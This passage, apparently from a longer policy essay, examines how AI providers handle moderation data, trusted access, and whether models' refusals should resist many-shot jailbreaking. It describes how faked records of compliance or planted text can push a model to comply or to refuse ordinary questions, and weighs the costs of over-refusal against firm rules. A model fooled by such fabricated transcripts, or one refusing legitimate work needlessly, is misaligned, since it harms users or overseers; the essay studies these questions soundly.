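Partial compliance could be worse for the filter than a flat refusal. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write toxic text about dominant groups more readily than about other groups. A company that kept whatever the model agreed to write would have many examples of abuse aimed at dominant groups and few of abuse aimed at marginalised ones. Its filter might then be least reliable at detecting abuse of marginalised groups, who most need it.

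Researchers often use models without refusal training. Chu and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters to write their harmful texts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1,357 of its 2,500 responses (54%), so the researchers discarded the rest.

A company can also collect real conversations and pay people to label them. This avoids generating new abuse, but the annotators have to read the abuse in the conversations. *WildGuard* paid annotators $2.50 for each request-reply pair they labelled, and their average pay of $17.78 an hour implies about seven pairs an hour. At that rate, labelling 10,000 pairs would cost $25,000 and take about 1,400 hours, even with only one annotator per pair.

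### Judging the output and not the prompt

A model that judged only the requested output could handle most moderation work, but it would have to infer what the user wants. It would still need a policy for translations, and it would refuse to write the filter's training data.

According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, its Azure service applies content filters to nearly all the OpenAI models it hosts, in categories that include hate and violence. A moderator's 200 examples could therefore trigger a filter even if the model itself would have labelled the next message.

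If models accept more harmful text, providers have to rely more on monitoring accounts for misuse. OpenAI says a model often lacks the context to detect misuse, and that the company may separately block requests or monitor unusual activity. Providers also make mistakes when they act against accounts. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* lists 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and 42,000 overturned decisions, or about one for every nine appeals. These figures cover every kind of ban, so they don't show how many moderators or researchers lost access by mistake.

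### Trusted access

Providers can also relax their safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. *Trusted access for cyber* offers security teams more permissive models by invitation, but they must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic has verification programmes in the same two fields and may negotiate different restrictions with government customers.

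None of these four programmes is designed for people who study harassment or extremism. Anthropic's surveillance rules don't prohibit content moderation, or legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies. They prohibit using its models to suggest whom to investigate or to monitor people in a police investigation. So a detective could probably ask Claude to explain a leaflet's legal status, but not to decide whether to investigate its author.

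Vetting also favours established institutions. A volunteer who moderates a small forum needs labels just as a large platform does, but may have no contract with the provider and no security team. A provider that grants access also has to trust that nobody at the institution will misuse it and that nobody will steal its credentials.

Researchers who study attacks face further restrictions. Anthropic requires prior authorization for jailbreaking its models, although its *Voluntary commitments* describes a bug bounty that rewards people for reporting weaknesses in its classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety bug bounty* excludes jailbreaks from its main programme, but the company sometimes invites researchers to private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks. Testing a new attack on a provider's model therefore requires permission, but explaining an attack from a transcript does not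 if the rule judges the output.

This kind of access may not be enough for independent study. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), AI researchers argue that they need model weights and training data, while OpenAI and Anthropic say restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported in November that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Without the weights, outsiders can measure how a defended model learns from labelled abuse, but they can't compare its internal mechanisms with those of the original.

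### Separate models

A provider can instead offer a different model for each kind of work. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes open models that classify content against a policy the user supplies. A moderator can run them privately, without asking for special access. But OpenAI recommends them for classification, not as general assistants, so they are a poor choice for translating a leaflet or explaining an attack.

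Narrower systems can also be less accurate. In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, the better of two specialised few-shot classifiers reached 62.9% on toxic comments with eight examples, more than 12 points below GPT-4o-mini's best score. On the hate speech dataset, the gap was about five points. Those classifiers are much simpler than gpt-oss-safeguard, so the comparison doesn't show how a modern moderation model would perform.

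A provider can also offer a separate, more permissive model. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses far fewer security requests than the standard model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*, and OpenAI reserves the least restricted version for authorised defenders of critical infrastructure. This approach requires both vetting users and maintaining another model, and a leak would give attackers a model with fewer safeguards.

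A developer who trains resistance to many-shot jailbreaking into a model's weights may also need to keep a version without that training. The developer can switch off a filter or change a system message for one vetted customer, but the trained resistance would remain in the weights. If the training had also weakened the model's ability to learn from labelled abuse, removing the filters wouldn't restore that ability, and moderators who needed it would have to use the other version.

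## Whether safe behaviour should withstand any amount of evidence in the prompt

Providers vet moderators using evidence from outside the conversation, but most users can offer only what they type or paste in. Developers therefore have to decide how far a prompt should change which requests a model refuses. Better training can't settle this, because developers could use it to make those refusals either easier or harder for a prompt to change.

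### Three kinds of invariance

The idea that a model's safety shouldn't depend on its prompt can mean at least three things:

- The number of demonstrations should not matter. A model that refuses a harmful request after one example of compliance should also refuse after a thousand.
- The source of the text should not matter. A model should respond in the same way whether a statement comes from the developer, the user or a web page.
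- Nothing in the prompt should matter except the request itself.

A developer can accept that the number of demonstrations should not change a model's safety behaviour, but still let that behaviour depend on who supplied the context and what it says. Suppose a poison centre builds an app on a commercial model and states in the system message that its own staff will be asking the questions. In that app, the model answers when asked what dose of a painkiller is fatal. In an ordinary chat, it handles the same question cautiously, whether the user has pasted in two answered calls or five hundred.

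The number of demonstrations deserves this special treatment because all the demonstrations in an attack have the same author. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. Anyone who can invent one answered call can invent five hundred, so the later ones add almost no evidence about whether the author is honest. The log-odds model counts each demonstration as fresh evidence because it treats them as independent. That is reasonable for the bank's filing codes, since each old message shows something new about how the staff sort their mail. The claim about number should therefore apply to compliance with harmful requests and not to learning in general.

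A very long run of answered dangerous questions might even be a reason to trust the user less, if attackers send such prompts more often than honest people do. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model showed a slight effect of this kind. This isn't strictly invariance either, but it makes the model more cautious, which would make it less helpful to a poison centre with a long, genuine log.

The claim that nothing in the prompt should matter is much harder to defend. A developer could approximate this behaviour with consistency training, which would teach the model to respond to a request as if it had appeared alone. But if a user mentioned wanting to poison a relative before asking about doses, the model would ignore the stated intent. One compromise would let context make a model more cautious but never less. Under this rule, the model would no longer answer the poison centre's staff.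 A stranger could also plant alarming text in a shared document to make the model refuse ordinary questions about it.

### Why a record of compliance should not count

Whoever writes the prompt chooses the evidence in it. A model's built-in role labels don't prove that a record is real, because developers can send "assistant" messages the model never wrote, as OpenAI notes in its October 2025 Model Spec. A statement is better evidence when it is hard to fake. Anyone can type an invented call log, but only someone who controls the poison centre's app can change its system message.

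Even a genuine record of a model giving harmful answers would be a poor reason to comply with another harmful request. If a model had explained how to harass 200 people, that would be a reason to fix the model rather than help with the next case. A model's earlier answers may show what a user wants or what an operator tolerates, but they lack the authority of a judge's precedents and don't make the next act any less harmful.

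*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says that using fixed rules rather than judgement makes most sense when errors would be very harmful, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The last two conditions fit many-shot jailbreaking well, because a model under attack may lack the judgement to notice the attack, and attackers have a reason to write longer prompts if those work better. Thomas Schelling made a related point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that an opponent has less to gain from pressing a party that visibly can't give in.

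Rules are also easier to test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. If a model must never help with a certain act, a tester can count any help as a failure, but if context may justify helping, the tester first has to judge whether it did.

However, fixed rules don't make testing complete. If 3,000 randomly chosen attack prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate for such prompts is probably below 0.1%, but an attacker can still write a kind of prompt the tests didn't include.

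### Why context should count

Askell and colleagues accept these advantages but generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. Rules fail in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee, and being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They also worry about what a model learns from following a rule blindly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, might come to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs.

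Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and gives no experiment there to support it. In a similar case, though, the effects of Gautam and colleagues' persona training spread from Hitler to Einstein. Training a model to refuse regardless of context might likewise teach it that context doesn't matter.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on context. They point out that a phishing email may look just like an ordinary one, because the malicious part is the web page it links to. The model that writes the email has no access to that page or to the recipient's identity. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model.

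Their argument supports giving the poison centre's staff a different answer from the one the general public gets, but not trusting the call log in an ordinary chat. If the facts that matter lie outside the prompt, a user's account of them is a weak substitute.

In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Jingyu Zhang and colleagues propose a way to supply some of those facts. They object to applying one safety standard to every culture and use, so they train models to follow a written description of what is allowed, which the developer places in the system message. Only authorised users can change the description, so the safety standard can vary with context, but a user can't override it with examples.

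A rule that no prompt can override also preserves the developer's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly treats questions about a common medicine as dangerous, affecting 1 in 10,000 conversations on a service that handles 100 million a day. It would mishandle 10,000 conversations a day, or 900,000 if a corrected version took 90 days to release. A human professional who misreads a rule affects far fewer people and can listen to an explanation.

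Developers can limit this drawback by keeping the rules easy to change. A model's safe behaviour can withstand anything in the prompt and still be changed in the next round of training. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, and Askell and colleagues expect parts of it to look wrong in retrospect. A rule that users can't change in a conversation is less worrying if the public can get the developer to change it later.

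A model trained to ignore harmful examples might also ignore good ones. SafeEnd protects a model by adding an example of a refusal, which wouldn't help a model that ignored every example of how an assistant handles dangerous requests. Similarly, a hospital might paste in fifty wrong answers about drug doses, each with a pharmacist's correction. A model that discounted the whole record because it contained harmful advice could repeat those errors.

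Letting examples add caution but never remove it would save SafeEnd but not fully solve the hospital's problem, because the pharmacist might sometimes correct the assistant for being too cautious.

### Changing a belief without changing a policy

Bayesians object to any rule that evidence can't change. Under Bayes' theorem, a possibility with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A model that assigned zero probability to the user being a real toxicologist would be reasoning badly.

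The reply is that a commitment concerns what the model will do, while a probability concerns what is true. A model can become much more confident that it is talking to a toxicologist and still decline. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let q be the probability that the user has a legitimate purpose, given the whole prompt. Let B be the benefit of helping such a user, and H the harm of helping someone with a bad purpose. Helping is worthwhile on average if:

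q·B > (1 − q)·H, which is the same as q > H/(B + H)

Attackers can copy any prompt that an honest user might write, so q has a ceiling. Suppose that even the most convincing prompt comes from an attacker one time in a hundred. The best policy then depends on the stakes:

| | Fatal dose of a painkiller | Help with a weapon that could kill thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Harm compared with benefit (H/B) | 10 | 10,000 |
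| q needed to justify helping | 90.9% | 99.99% |
| Highest q that a prompt can support | 99% | 99% |
| Best policy | Let context decide | Always refuse |

These numbers are invented, but the structure of the argument doesn't depend on them. Always refusing is the right policy for the weapon, even though q is never zero and changes freely with the evidence. Applied to the painkiller, the same policy would turn away many honest people and cause more harm than it prevents.

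A perfect reasoner wouldn't need a commitment, because it could do this calculation each time and would always refuse to help with the weapon. But a long attack might push a real model's estimate of q to 99.999%, higher than the evidence can support, and a commitment protects against that error.

The philosopher Richard Holton has studied the same problem in people. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he argues that temptation often changes a person's judgement as well as their desires. Someone who has resolved to stop drinking may sincerely conclude, with a glass in front of them, that one drink would be fine. Holton argues that people form resolutions to withstand such changes, and that it can be rational not to reopen the question. A developer who expects long prompts to distort a model's judgement has a similar reason to train it to refuse firmly.

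The comparison is imperfect because Holton's drinker made their own resolution, whereas a developer trains the commitment into the model. Askell and colleagues try to reduce this difference by explaining their reasons to Claude in the hope that it will agree. But who made the commitment matters little to a user who is wrongly refused.

Jon Elster discusses a different kind of safeguard in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it, so he had his crew tie him to the mast rather than rely on his willpower. A separate filter on a model's output is more like the ropes than trained refusal is, because it could keep working after a long prompt had changed the model's judgement, as long as the prompt didn't fool the filter too.

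Separating belief from policy also assumes that a model can predict that the assistant in a transcript will comply and still not comply itself. A person can do this, but a model that has learned only to predict text can't, because all it does is produce the reply it predicts. Later training has to give the model the ability to predict one reply and produce another.

Zhao and colleagues found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests that a model partly separates its predictions about the transcript from its decisions about how to act. But the power laws that Anil and colleagues found in fully trained assistants show how easily enough demonstrations could turn such a prediction into a decision.

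### What Anthropic has fixed

Anthropic applies fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, to only a few behaviours. besthub.dev's summary, *Anthropic Releases New Claude Constitution*, lists seven, including bans on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, attacking critical infrastructure and producing sexual material involving children. Anthropic still describes the constitution, first published in January 2026, as the final authority on its vision for Claude.

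Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep to the hard constraints even if it has "somehow been convinced that ethics requires otherwise". They also want its support for human oversight to withstand both bad arguments and Claude's confidence in its own reasoning. Anthropic explains, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that it sets these limits mainly because its attempt to give Claude good values may fail. This separates belief from policy, since Claude may find an argument convincing and still not act on it.

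Outside these limits, Claude is supposed to weigh its priorities together, so context can change the answer. Anthropic concedes in *Claude's new constitution*, its announcement of the document, that bright lines can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly.

### What OpenAI lets a prompt change

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the ranking of authority is essentially the same as before, and the document itself remains the only source of the highest rules, which OpenAI calls root rules. The October 2025 version explains the ranking in detail:

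| Level | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No sexual content involving minors | Nothing in the conversation |
| System | Rules that vary with the user's age | OpenAI's system messages |
| Developer or user default | Limiting side effects (a user default since October 2026) | An explicit instruction from someone with enough authority |
| Guideline | Not swearing | Context alone, such as a request to talk like a pirate |

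The assistant's own messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority. Under the 2025 version, the model also must not let them influence how it interprets higher-authority rules.

This ranking leaves room for most benign in-context learning. A run of one-word answers can change a guideline-level default, but 500 examples of compliance have no more authority over a root rule than one. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules in the 2026 revision so that models can adapt more to users' preferences, which probably gives examples more influence over style.

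The ranking is hard to apply to demonstrations, though, because they don't instruct the model to do anything. A rule that denies authority to commands in a pasted transcript doesn't cover a transcript that contains no commands. A new rule comes closer to covering such a transcript. KIberblick reports that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. If a bank's system message tells the model to use the codes in the staff handbook, and a customer pastes in hundreds of messages with different codes, the model should still use the handbook's codes.

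Another root rule, in the 2026 version, requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task shows signs of being a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The model may conclude that it is probably in a test, but it shouldn't act on that conclusion. The rule is weaker than a hard constraint because an explicit statement can override it.

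Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's approach of duties and rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character. The contrast is real, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are also defaults that users and developers can change. Both companies set a few fixed limits and let the rest depend on context. Both also admit that their models don't always follow their guidelines, so the guidelines show the intended behaviour but not how well the models resist an attack.

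### Borderline requests

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's document because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. A commitment is also easiest to defend when the request is for a weapon, and harder to defend when the request is less clear-cut.

The poison centre's log in an ordinary chat is one of these. The stakes are too low for a permanent refusal, but the log could be fake. The model could give a partial answer that describes the symptoms of an overdose and says when to call for emergency help, without naming a fatal dose. If this kept 80% of the benefit and 10% of the harm, q would need to exceed only about 56%, instead of 91% for the full answer, so the model would have less need to decide whether the log is real.

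A firm commitment to safe behaviour would disadvantage a virologist whose prompt contains a genuine record of 300 answered questions about a dangerous pathogen. The model would refuse the next question if a fixed limit covered it, even though answering would do no harm. Frederick Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that having a rule means applying it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. If people set the rule aside in every such case, they are just following the purpose, and the rule makes no difference. Stopping an attacker with the same prompt therefore means wrongly refusing the virologist too. Trusted access reduces this problem by letting the virologist prove their identity outside the conversation.

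A commitment also protects only against requests that the model recognises as harmful. Anthropic intends its hard constraints for flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be breaking one, and leaves unclear cases to Claude's judgement. This avoids many needless refusals, but it makes the constraint depend on a belief that an attack may change. Commitments are therefore most reliable when the request itself makes clear what the user wants.

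Insults fall outside these fixed limits, and OpenAI treats even swearing as something that context can allow. A user who writes 256 rude replies into a prompt may want another one, for example for a novel. The case for resisting is stronger when a stranger has planted the examples in a document that the user asked the model to read. For insults, then, who supplied the examples should matter much more than how many there are.
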